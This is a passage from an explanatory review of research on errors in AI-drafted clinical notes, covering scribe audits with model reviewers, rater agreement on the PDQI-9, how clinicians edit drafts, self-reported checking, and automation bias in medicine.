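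Shemtob and colleagues don't say how long the ratings took. They report that clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a record before summarising it. At that pace, reading the 30 records assigned to each rater would have taken about three and a half hours. The blinding did not work well, as raters correctly guessed whether a clinician or the AI had written a summary 89.8% of the time. The raters were also the study's authors. They could have checked summaries more closely when they suspected AI had written them, which would raise the detection rate for errors in AI text and make the comparison less favourable to the AI.

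The researchers had three raters per summary, so they could have applied Pólya's method. They published the number of separate incidents but not how many raters noticed each one, so 11 and 12 could be nearly all the inaccuracies or a small part of them.

In the Davis pilot, doctors judged the scribe's drafts from memory, typically answering the survey 3.9 hours after the visit. The paper mentions no time limit for answering. The doctors assessed 356 of the 7,545 drafts that the scribe produced in two months. Taylor and colleagues had asked each of the 31 doctors to assess 20, or 620 in total.

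For catching some errors, a doctor's memory of the visit is more useful than the chart. In 9.3% of the notes, doctors found what the survey called an accidental inclusion, something said in the visit that the software had put in the wrong place or attributed to the wrong person. In one case, the software listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's, which a doctor who was in the room can catch at once.

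If a doctor has forgotten a detail or never thought it important, a draft that sounds right could fill the gap without the doctor noticing. The doctors reported no concerns about 242 of the 356 notes (68%). Nobody checked these against a recording, so the survey can't show how many were free of errors.

### An audit of three commercial scribes

Someone with the transcript and plenty of time should find more errors. In *One note in three* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tried to count the errors in scribe notes without relying on busy clinicians to notice them. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C, and obtained 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. None of the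 scribes had access to a patient record.

Language models did most of the reviewing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times. In each of 11 readings it looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented fact, and in the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each compared these candidates with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

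This panel rejected about nine in ten candidate errors and kept 618. These appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The share was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C, but these figures don't rank the products fairly. Scribe A received written transcripts while the others received audio, and it supplied half of the notes because it wrote two for each consultation. The 618 findings also include repeats, which one grouping by a model reduced to about 265 distinct errors.

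Some errors would be nearly impossible to see without the transcript. For ten remote consultations, Scribes B and C wrote up the patient's account as a physical examination. In one telephone call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient but cannot, but Scribe C's note has an examination section that describes the rash. The next doctor to read it would believe that a colleague had looked at the skin. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of their other consultations were remote, so they can't say how often the scribes make this mistake.

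The largest group of errors, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. Another halved the dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Because of that entry, a later doctor might withhold aspirin, a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack.

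The test conditions probably contributed to other errors. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A scribe inside a hospital's own system could take the name from the chart. Excluding invented identities and dates reduces the share of faulty notes from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked small samples of the panel's work. A physician who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The samples also contained 13 candidates that the panel had rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors, so they turned down one item out of 46 overall. Fox and colleagues accept that nearly everything the models flagged may have been a real error, or that clinicians may tend to agree when someone points to a possible error and asks about it.

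The lead author gives an address at Composo, where the team carried out the study, and the authors build commercial evaluation tools. That business would benefit if buyers followed the paper's advice and asked scribe vendors hard questions about how they measure errors. The authors used none of their own products in the measurements, and they have published their prompts and all 618 findings. The scribes' terms of use kept them from publishing the notes, so outsiders can compare each finding with the transcript but not with the full note.

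### How strict the reviewer is

The 31.3% depends heavily on the instruction to reject anything debatable. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes under a more lenient instruction. The new instruction was to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want to correct it before the note went into the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

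| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidate errors verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Panel with tiebreak | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction, from strict to lenient, raised the share of candidate errors that were verified from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient review kept every error that the strict panel had kept and added 889 more. The same notes could therefore be used to report that one in four is faulty or that nearly all are, and the researchers do not claim that either is the true rate. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did under the same strict instruction.

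Strictness affects some types of error more than others. Across the full audit, the panel verified 32.2% of the candidate errors in doses and measured values and 24.6% of the candidate fabrications, but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript. Omissions are more open to dispute, as the disagreements between the two clinicians in the *OmitEHR* test suggest, so a reviewer told to reject will nearly always find a reason. The team re-examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected a quarter of them because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

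As a result, omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits that relied on human reviewers. The audit may understate how often these scribes leave things out, since its reviewers may also have missed omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the same team (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), found that model reviewers detect omissions little better than chance when asked in the usual way. Counting notes instead of errors brings *One note in three* closer to the doctors' own reports, with an omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% in the Davis pilot. The methods have almost nothing in common, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

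The audit did not measure how often clinicians catch errors, because no clinician read the notes in order to sign them. Fox and colleagues expect clinicians to miss fluent mistakes such as an invented calendar date, which makes a note look careful. They say this expectation is an inference from what the errors look like.

The closest thing to a measurement of what clinicians miss is in a preprint by Bergman and colleagues, which *One note in three* cites. All its authors are affiliated with the vendor whose scribe they evaluated. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the scribe's notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians recognised only about a quarter of the faulty notes. Some of its flags were probably trivial or wrong, so the clinicians' real rate may be higher. Still, the figure is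 hard to reconcile with the audit, in which two clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items. Clinicians may miss many errors on their own yet readily agree that an error is real once someone has pointed it out.

### Scores on the PDQI-9

Human raters have their own standards, and most studies don't measure how much these differ. Many studies use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), in which raters score a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and comprehensibility, for a total of 9 to 45. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of notes in the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes the scale as valid and highly reliable, and defines an accurate note as one that is true and free of incorrect information.

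Later studies of scribe notes give much less reason for confidence. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which two raters scored each of 220 emergency department notes. The correlation between the two scores was 0.07, so one rater's score barely predicted the other's. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, residents used eight of the items to score model-written summaries of 31 phone calls. Pairs of raters gave identical scores 62% of the time, but after correction for chance their agreement averaged 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

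*A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* had two groups of evaluators score 55 notes that a scribe produced from Arabic and English conversations. On whether a note was free from hallucination, the groups gave the same score 74.5% of the time and were never more than a point apart. Yet the intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently raters tell better notes from worse ones, was 0.00. This can happen when nearly every note gets high marks, because the evaluators agree that the notes are generally good but not on which ones contain something invented.

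Agreement was better in *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports*, where two reviewers using an adapted version reached an intraclass correlation of 0.744. That figure is for the average over eight items, which smooths out disagreement about any one of them. The reports also came from before and after a new method was introduced, so their quality may have varied more than that of the scribe notes.

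Poor agreement among raters doesn't in itself favour model-written text. If raters differ at random, averaging many scores can still show which group of notes they like better. Researchers continue to use the scale this way. NEJM Clinician describes a recent study, led by the Veterans Health Administration, in which six blinded raters used a modified PDQI-9 to score each note, written either by one of 11 AI scribes or by a human clinician. But averaging six scores can't correct a mistake that all six raters make or show which notes contain a dangerous error.

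Good agreement between raters would not show that their ratings are accurate, because two raters who overlook the same invented appointment agree perfectly. In Gao and colleagues' study, cardiac surgeons agreed more about correctness than about any other quality. The intraclass correlation for the average of all 15 surgeons was 0.77 for correctness, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 for the other qualities, such as readability and completeness. Yet most of their lowest scores for correctness were for dates that the model had right.

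## What survives when clinicians edit a draft

The cardiac surgeons could only score the text in front of them. Clinicians who edit a draft can also correct it, and the corrected version is the one that enters the record. An error gets into that version if the editor doesn't notice it, or notices it and leaves it alone. Editors can also make mistakes of their own, for example by cutting a sentence that mattered:

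errors after editing = errors in the draft − errors removed + errors introduced

To measure what share of errors editors remove, researchers have to count the errors before and after editing. Many studies have only one of these counts.

### Hospital courses at NYU

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested a summarising tool built into Epic's records software. They randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions of four to eight days from December 2023 at the three main campuses of NYU Langone Health in New York. Each admission had two hospital course summaries, one written by the patient's clinicians and one by the tool, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

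Ten residents volunteered to edit these texts without knowing who or what had written each one. To imitate a busy ward, the researchers gave them 10 minutes to read a patient's chart, without the original discharge narrative, and 3 minutes to improve each hospital course. Their written standard was that each text should be complete, concise, cohesive and "confabulation-free", meaning accurate and free of hallucinations or erroneous entries.

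On average, the residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. The percentage is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. The residents changed about 617 characters in each model text and 782 in each physician text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's texts were longer, at 282 words against 226, which lowers the percentage for the same number of changes.

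Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions without knowing who had written them. They also had 10 minutes with the chart. Two attendings judged each pair, making 200 comparisons in total. They found the model-based versions more complete and saw no clear difference in conciseness or cohesion.

On freedom from confabulation, they preferred the physician-based version in 52 comparisons and the model-based version in 19, and saw no difference in 129. In 43 of the 52, the preference was only slight. The two kinds of text had about equal totals when the researchers added up all four qualities, but that total gives an invented fact no more weight than a wordy paragraph.

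The statistical evidence is a little weaker than the 200 comparisons suggest. The researchers analysed them as independent, although they covered only 100 pairs of texts. Two attendings judging the same pair gave exactly the same answer only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality being judged. The preference for the physician-based versions on accuracy is probably real but small. Nobody assessed whether any of the surviving errors could have harmed a patient.

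### Why more errors survived in the model's text

Small and colleagues' study can't quite show that model drafts lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now, though they describe their result as the first evidence that this may happen. The attendings judged only texts that residents had edited, so nobody knows how many fabrications each version contained beforehand. The physician-written hospital courses had also just been improved by a second doctor, so the comparison is with better text than hospitals have now.

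Suppose the edited model texts contained 20 fabrications and the edited physician texts contained 10. If the unedited texts had contained 40 and 20, the residents removed half of the fabrications from each set and had no special trouble with the model's prose. If both sets had started with 25, the residents removed 60% from the physicians' texts but only 20% from the model's. The attendings' ratings would be the same in both cases.

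The first of these is easier to believe. The tool used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, like the one that often invented details in Williams and colleagues' emergency summaries. It also needed an unusual workaround because a whole admission was too long for GPT-4 to read at once. GPT-3.5 condensed each note, GPT-4 merged the results into daily summaries, and the final text drew largely on those. Small and colleagues say that this process often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can read much longer records, so the workaround is no longer necessary.

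Residents may have edited the model's text less because its drafts were better, and the higher scores for completeness support this. But the researchers had spent six weeks tuning the tool's instructions to their own standard and had included examples, while the clinicians who wrote the originals were doing their usual paperwork. A text can closely match a standard in coverage and structure and still contain more false statements, so lighter editing could still leave more errors.

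The residents had 10 minutes to read a patient's notes and 3 minutes to edit the model's hospital course. A person can read about 2,500 words in 10 minutes, and the notes from one hospital stay can run to more than twice that. Reading the hospital course once takes more than a minute of the editing time. Small and colleagues accept that these limits may have inflated the number of errors that got through.

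The time limits were the same for both kinds of text, so time can explain the difference only if the model's text needed more checking. That is plausible if it contained more fabrications, which take longer to check than inaccuracies. The residents may also have spent the time differently. They added 359 characters to the average physician text but only 197 to the average model text, where about two thirds of their changes were deletions. Editors usually have to check the chart to fill a gap, but they can trim a wordy sentence without opening it.

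In their commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest that residents may have missed subtle errors because the review was short and they didn't know the patients. A doctor who had looked after the patient all week would probably notice if the summary put the antibiotics before the fever. But hospital doctors work in shifts, and the one who signs the summary sometimes took over the patient that morning, so the study is fairly realistic for that doctor.

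Fluency has less support here as an explanation for missed errors. When the attendings discussed the texts as a group, they attributed many of the model's confabulations to awkward language and events in the wrong order. If awkward wording caused many of the errors that survived editing, fluency can't explain why reviewers missed those. It may still have hidden others, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

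Deference to a machine is also a weak explanation, because the residents did not know which texts a model had written. Some may have guessed, since the model's texts varied much less in length than the physicians' (a standard deviation of 31 words against 135). Small and colleagues still list automation bias as a possible cause, along with the tool's processing steps, its instructions and the study design.

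### An invented splint in Seoul

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, did check the AI drafts for errors before anyone edited them. At a large teaching hospital in Seoul, they adapted Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to write emergency discharge notes. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for the same 50 past cases in a simulated records system, first manually and then, after an hour's break, by editing the model's drafts. This produced 300 notes of each kind. The median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

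Three other emergency physicians scored the handwritten notes, the raw drafts and the assisted notes from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

| Quality | Written by hand | Raw draft | Draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The assisted notes scored higher than the handwritten ones on every quality, but lower than the raw drafts for completeness and correctness. By this measure, physicians made the drafts shorter and very slightly worse. Cutting a draft for brevity can create new omissions by removing true and useful facts.

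The differences are small, and some may come from the study's design. Raters saw each raw draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and may have learned to recognise it. When Song and colleagues kept only the first rating of each case, the assisted notes scored clearly higher than the handwritten notes only on usefulness, and clearly higher than the raw drafts only on conciseness. The raters agreed least about correctness, with an intraclass correlation of 0.39.

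In a separate audit, the researchers found six omissions and one fabrication in the 50 drafts. The fabrication was a statement that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced physician left it in.

This result doesn't establish a detection rate of 83%, because only six people were tested on a single error, and some fabrications are much easier to spot than others. Each physician had also written a note on the same patient by hand an hour or so earlier, so they had a good chance of remembering that there was no splint. The draft was short too, and a made-up appointment would be harder to spot in a summary of a week-long admission.

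Song and colleagues checked whether physicians had included the omitted items when writing notes by hand. In 21 of the 36 relevant notes (58%), the physicians had left out the same thing. The researchers conclude that the items were not critical for safety. That may be right, but physicians can all forget the same important thing, especially when they write a note in about a minute.

The other 15 handwritten notes included the item, so the physicians who wrote them evidently thought it worth recording. It would be useful to know whether they put it back when they edited the draft, but the audit compared the omissions only with the handwritten notes. The study therefore has a before-and-after result for one fabrication but none for omissions, which were six times as common.

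The edited notes stayed close to the drafts. On a 0-to-1 scale of overlap in wording, Song and colleagues found that the average edited note scored 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the same physician's handwritten note. One physician's edited notes, however, were about as close to that physician's own earlier wording as to the draft. So a draft influences what most physicians record, and the physician has to remember to add anything it leaves out.

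### Replies to patients

An early study, which Mass General Brigham announced in 2024, also found that clinicians who edit AI-written replies stay close to the draft. Researchers there had GPT-4 generate 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question. Six radiation oncologists answered the questions, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's replies without being told whether a person or a model had written them. The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the answers the oncologists had written themselves.

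The oncologists considered 58.3% of the drafts fit to send without changes. They judged that 7.1% could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and that 0.6% could lead to death, most often because the draft did not tell the patient urgently enough to seek care. They also thought a person had written 31% of the model's replies, so the blinding only partly worked. The study is a useful record of how doctors handled drafts from an early GPT-4, but its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

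*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 real messages at Stanford from late 2024 and early 2025, each with the draft that the records software had produced. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts and discarded 1,438. A language model then checked each draft for 59 types of error, with up to five similar past exchanges as a guide to how the clinicians normally reply.

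The used drafts contained 36 errors (0.27 per draft), and the discarded drafts contained 989 (0.69 per draft). Clinicians seem to have avoided drafts with obvious faults. Used drafts were 8 percentage points less likely to answer the patient's question incompletely and 4 points less likely to lack empathy. Wrong names and details from another patient's chart were also rarer in them.

A few types of error were slightly more frequent in the drafts that clinicians used. Failure to direct the patient to more urgent care was up by 1.1 points, wrong guidance on standard care by 0.9, and missing advice about when to seek help by 0.4. Chen and colleagues had expected clinicians to miss subtle errors like these and say the results confirmed their intuition.

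With only 132 used drafts, a rise of 1.1 points amounts to one or two messages, which is too few to support that conclusion. The data support a more modest but still worrying one. Clinicians were much less likely to use drafts with visible flaws, but there is no sign that they were any less likely to use drafts that missed an emergency.

The error counts are rough. The model and a physician both labelled 100 messages, and their lists of errors matched exactly for 50. The physician confirmed 44% of the errors the model named, and the model found 58% of those the physician named. Some of the model's categories, such as "message too short", are more about taste than safety.

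Chen and colleagues counted errors in the drafts before clinicians edited them. A clinician who used a draft that didn't mention the emergency department may have added advice to go there before sending it. The study therefore shows which drafts clinicians chose to use, but the number of errors that reached patients is unknown.

### Errors that doctors see and leave

Besides overlooking errors, doctors also leave in advice they disagree with, as Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Editing with AI*. Nine ophthalmologists at two branches of an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: by writing from scratch, by editing a GPT-4o draft directly, and by telling GPT-4o what to change. Three different doctors answered each question, one in each way.

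When doctors edited the drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144 (23.6%). One reason was that most drafts were good, but in the group discussions afterwards, doctors also said they often left an answer alone if it was "not completely wrong". One draft told patients they could wash their hair a week after surgery. A surgeon left this in although he would have said two weeks, explaining that he had "edited only where there was strong disagreement".

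Lack of time doesn't seem to have been the cause. Sharma and colleagues' averages imply that doctors spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, and the drafts, at around 60 words, take some 15 seconds to read. The doctors had no chart to search, because they were answering general questions about an operation that each of them performs at least ten times a week. The surgeon noticed the one-week advice, compared it with his own and decided that the difference wasn't worth an edit.

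Leaving advice in a draft because it is "not completely wrong" may be reasonable, since surgeons differ on what to advise. Some of the doctors thought a hospital would welcome uniform advice. But that threshold also lets through small errors that matter to a particular patient. A researcher who looks only at the final text can't tell whether the doctor accepted such an error or never saw it. The difference matters because highlighting a doubtful sentence would help a doctor who had missed the error, but not one who had read it and let it stand.

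The doctors did correct some serious mistakes. In text for patients, GPT-4o wrote that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, although they use needles for some steps. One surgeon corrected the sentence by hand, and another told the model to delete it. One doctor objected to a draft's instruction to fast for six hours, when two is enough for an operation under local anaesthetic.

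Doctors who were not involved in writing a given answer then rated it for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without knowing how it had been produced. The answers based on drafts did better on all three than those written from scratch. They were also longer, averaging more than 330 characters compared with 90, so the raters may have been rewarding detail.

Errors in a fluent draft may also go uncorrected because the draft is hard to edit. One doctor disliked editing directly because any new sentence had to match the draft's grammatical standard, and finding the right place for it took time and thought. A busy doctor may therefore notice that a warning is missing and still not add it. This is based on one participant's view, but it could be tested by comparing how doctors edit the same draft written as smooth prose and as a rough list.

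Giving GPT-4o instructions made this easier, and raters found the resulting answers slightly less likely to cause harm than those the doctors edited directly. But five times GPT-4o did not make the change the doctor asked for. For example, it deleted the second sentence when told to delete the third. The system marked its changes in colour, and the doctors could spot the mistakes and recover.

### What the amount of editing measures

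Hospitals can easily count how many characters a clinician changes in a draft, but evidence from Dartmouth suggests that much of this count reflects differences between clinicians rather than the quality of the draft. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how many edits a clinician would need to turn a model's draft into the reply that the clinician would have written.

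They did this by comparing the draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message, sentence by sentence. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers, so the clinician would have to add the rest. Precision is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, so the clinician would have to delete the rest. The score they call edit-F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

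The researchers argue that if additions and deletions take equal effort, a score of 0.25 means the draft saves about 25% of the editing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions about what good replies contain, scored 0.26, the best of the commercial models they tried. Its draft covered 43% of the clinician's reply, but only 20% of the draft matched that reply.

They then had three clinicians reply to the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The score was 0.24, so a colleague's reply would save a clinician about as much editing as the best model's draft. Unless clinicians are wrong about three quarters of what they write to patients, most of the changes this method predicts are differences in emphasis, style and judgement rather than corrections of errors.

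No clinician in the study edited a draft. A model trained on clinicians' annotations did the matching, and the authors say that their hospital network does not yet allow their models to run on live messages. Dartmouth's own news article, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, reports that physicians may spend more time editing than they would writing, but the team has not yet studied how long editing takes. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in the article that a draft would help much only if physicians changed less than 30% of it.

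The drafts also differed from clinicians' replies in a way that matters for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models with minimal instructions did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. In an example from the news article, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The draft said she might need to change her diet because of the medication. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

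When a draft fails to ask the patient a necessary question, the error is harder to catch than when it leaves out something in the chart. For example, if a patient's pregnancy isn't recorded, a clinician who checks every sentence of the draft against the chart won't find that the draft should have asked about it. To notice, they have to think about the patient's message afresh, which is harder when a reply is already written.

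Drafts from recent models may need less editing, by clinicians' own estimates. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing the source. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, where lower is better, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, and replies from systems that the researchers' institution had set up with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The clinicians did not actually edit the replies, and Cao and colleagues say that their study did not establish clinical safety.

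Edits to visit notes have more to do with facts. In the 200 encounters behind *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians most often changed orders for procedures and tests (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and descriptions of diagnoses (25.9%). They changed language style much less often (7.2%). Doctors who were in the room evidently correct content as well as style, but these figures don't include the mistakes they missed.

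How carefully clinicians check a draft also depends on what is at stake for them. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, those whose notes involve complex reasoning and face more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported spending more effort on corrections. Some used the software only for the sections they found reliable. Most edited notes before signing, and they edited the assessment and plan most heavily. Doctors know what they think and intend to do, so they can recognize errors in that section without consulting the chart or a recording, but they have no such automatic check for a false detail in the patient's history.

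### How much users say they check

In the editing studies, clinicians knew that researchers were watching. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of what clinicians do when they aren't being watched. Between January and March 2026, 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, answered its questions. Of these, 56 used a language model for documentation at least weekly, mostly to write letters and discharge summaries, and nearly all of the 56 used ChatGPT.

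The regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Of these users, 64.3% had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. While 73.2% said they were concerned about factual errors, their average trust in the tools' accuracy was 44 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Users who trusted the tools more reported checking less. The correlation was −0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.53 to −0.06), so the relationship could be fairly strong or almost nil. Users who had encountered a serious error checked 74.1% of outputs, against 63.5% for those who had not. Stoiacovici and colleagues think encountering an error may make people more careful. But it is at least as likely that people who check more outputs find more errors, and a survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

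The 70% is probably too high, because people tend to overstate habits they know they should have. Fewer than half of the invited staff replied, and those who did may be more conscientious than average. But an output that nobody checked line by line may still be correct, and users may have skimmed routine letters and saved their attention for drug lists.

The survey question doesn't specify what checking involves. A reviewer can read a discharge summary line by line and check only whether each line makes sense, without opening the chart. That would catch a splint wrongly recorded for a patient who came in with a cough, but not one wrongly recorded for a patient with a sprained wrist, unless the reviewer was there or looks it up.

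## Deference to a machine and other explanations

The Romanian clinicians who trusted their software more also said they checked it less. Researchers call a strong form of this habit automation bias, and papers on clinical AI often cite it when doctors accept a wrong answer. But doctors also accept wrong answers from colleagues and referral letters, so a doctor's mistake with an AI draft doesn't by itself show that the machine's authority contributed.

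### What automation bias means

The idea comes from research on aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, they rely on the machine's signal instead of looking for themselves.

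This can lead to errors of commission, such as a pilot shutting down a healthy engine because a warning light came on, and errors of omission, such as a pilot overlooking a failing engine because no light came on. "Error of omission" is an awkward term here because it refers to a person's failure to notice or act, not to a fact missing from a note. If a draft leaves out an allergy and the doctor assumes the draft is complete, the draft has an omission and the doctor makes an error of omission.

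Automation bias can exist even when software is useful overall. In *Automation bias*, a review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) say that most research finds better overall performance with software that supports clinical decisions, but they are concerned that people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, relate automation bias to complacency, in which people managing several tasks stop watching the automated one closely. They conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Having only one note to review may not protect a clinician much. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found the bias in single tasks too, typically where people were making a diagnosis and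 the machine's answer was hard to check. They also found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

The definition doesn't require people to trust machines more than they trust each other. A doctor who believes everyone, and so believes the software too, fits it as long as the software's answer replaces checking. Many people who use the term seem to mean something narrower, that the doctor would have checked the same statement if a colleague had made it. Evidence that doctors accept software's answers without checking doesn't necessarily show that they would have checked a colleague's.

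### One wrong dose, four explanations

Suppose a patient takes 125 micrograms a day of digoxin, a heart drug, and an AI-drafted discharge summary gives the dose as 250. Some patients take 250, so the sentence looks normal, and the doctor signs the summary.

Fluency could be the cause, if the sentence read so smoothly that the doctor felt no need to question it. The doctor would then have been more likely to catch the same dose in a clumsy note, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

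If automation bias explains the error, the doctor accepted the number because it came from software that had read the chart, and so never opened the drug list. This explanation doesn't depend on the quality of the prose, since a bare "250" in a box could have had the same effect. If the deference is specific to machines, the doctor would have checked the same figure from a colleague.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point when working out an answer. A doctor who sees 250 in the draft and considers whether it suits a frail patient with weak kidneys may think a cut to 125 is cautious enough, whereas a doctor starting from a blank line might have chosen 62.5. Any first draft could have this effect, including one by a colleague. Anchoring is less relevant to what dose the chart gives, because the doctor can look that up rather than estimate it. But a draft can also steer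 which subjects the doctor writes about, as seems to have happened in Seoul.

Lastly, the doctor may simply have had bad information. They needed a dose, and the summary gave the wrong one. If the software gets 49 doses out of 50 right, believing it most of the time is reasonable. A pharmacist's letter with the same mistake would have misled the doctor just as easily.

All four could apply to the same doctor. In the dermatology experiment, for instance, more of the physicians given written explanations deferred to the AI when its diagnosis came before their own, which fits both anchoring and automation bias.

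### Wrong advice without prose

Some of the clearest medical evidence on automation bias comes from systems that produce almost no text. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students in the final two years of their degrees prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each list of requested drugs included one that was dangerous for that patient, for example because of its dose or its interaction with another drug.

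Each student worked through some cases with no alerts, some with correct alerts and some with wrong ones. In the cases with wrong alerts, the system gave no alert for the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one. Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were usually accurate but sometimes wrong, and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system.

| Share of cases in which the student | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
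|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

In this experiment, students did worse with wrong alerts than the group without alerts did, and much better with correct alerts. A hospital would therefore have to consider how often each kind occurs.

The effect was larger for wrong drugs than for wrong doses. Students missed 57 wrong drugs without alerts and 116 with wrong alerts. They missed 55 wrong doses without alerts and 72 with wrong alerts, and part of that smaller rise occurred because the wrong-alert condition had about a tenth more usable cases.

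Fluency can't explain much of this, since the alerts were generic warnings with a few details. Bad information better explains why students left out safe drugs, because the alerts about those drugs were false. It works less well for the dangerous drugs, which triggered no alert, though students might reasonably have taken the lack of an alert to mean that a drug was safe, which would also be bad information. Or they may have stopped looking once the false alert gave them a problem to fix.

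Radiologists have shown similar effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale of suspicion. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. To build trust, they made the first 10 correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

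Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% with a correct suggestion to 19.8% with a wrong one. Among the very experienced, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were only categories on a scale, so people can often follow wrong suggestions even without fluent prose. The comparison doesn't include the same suggestions from a person, so it can't show how much of the fall happened because the radiologists thought the suggestions came from an AI.

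### The Lahore trial

A trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan comes closer to the way doctors use language models. It included 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

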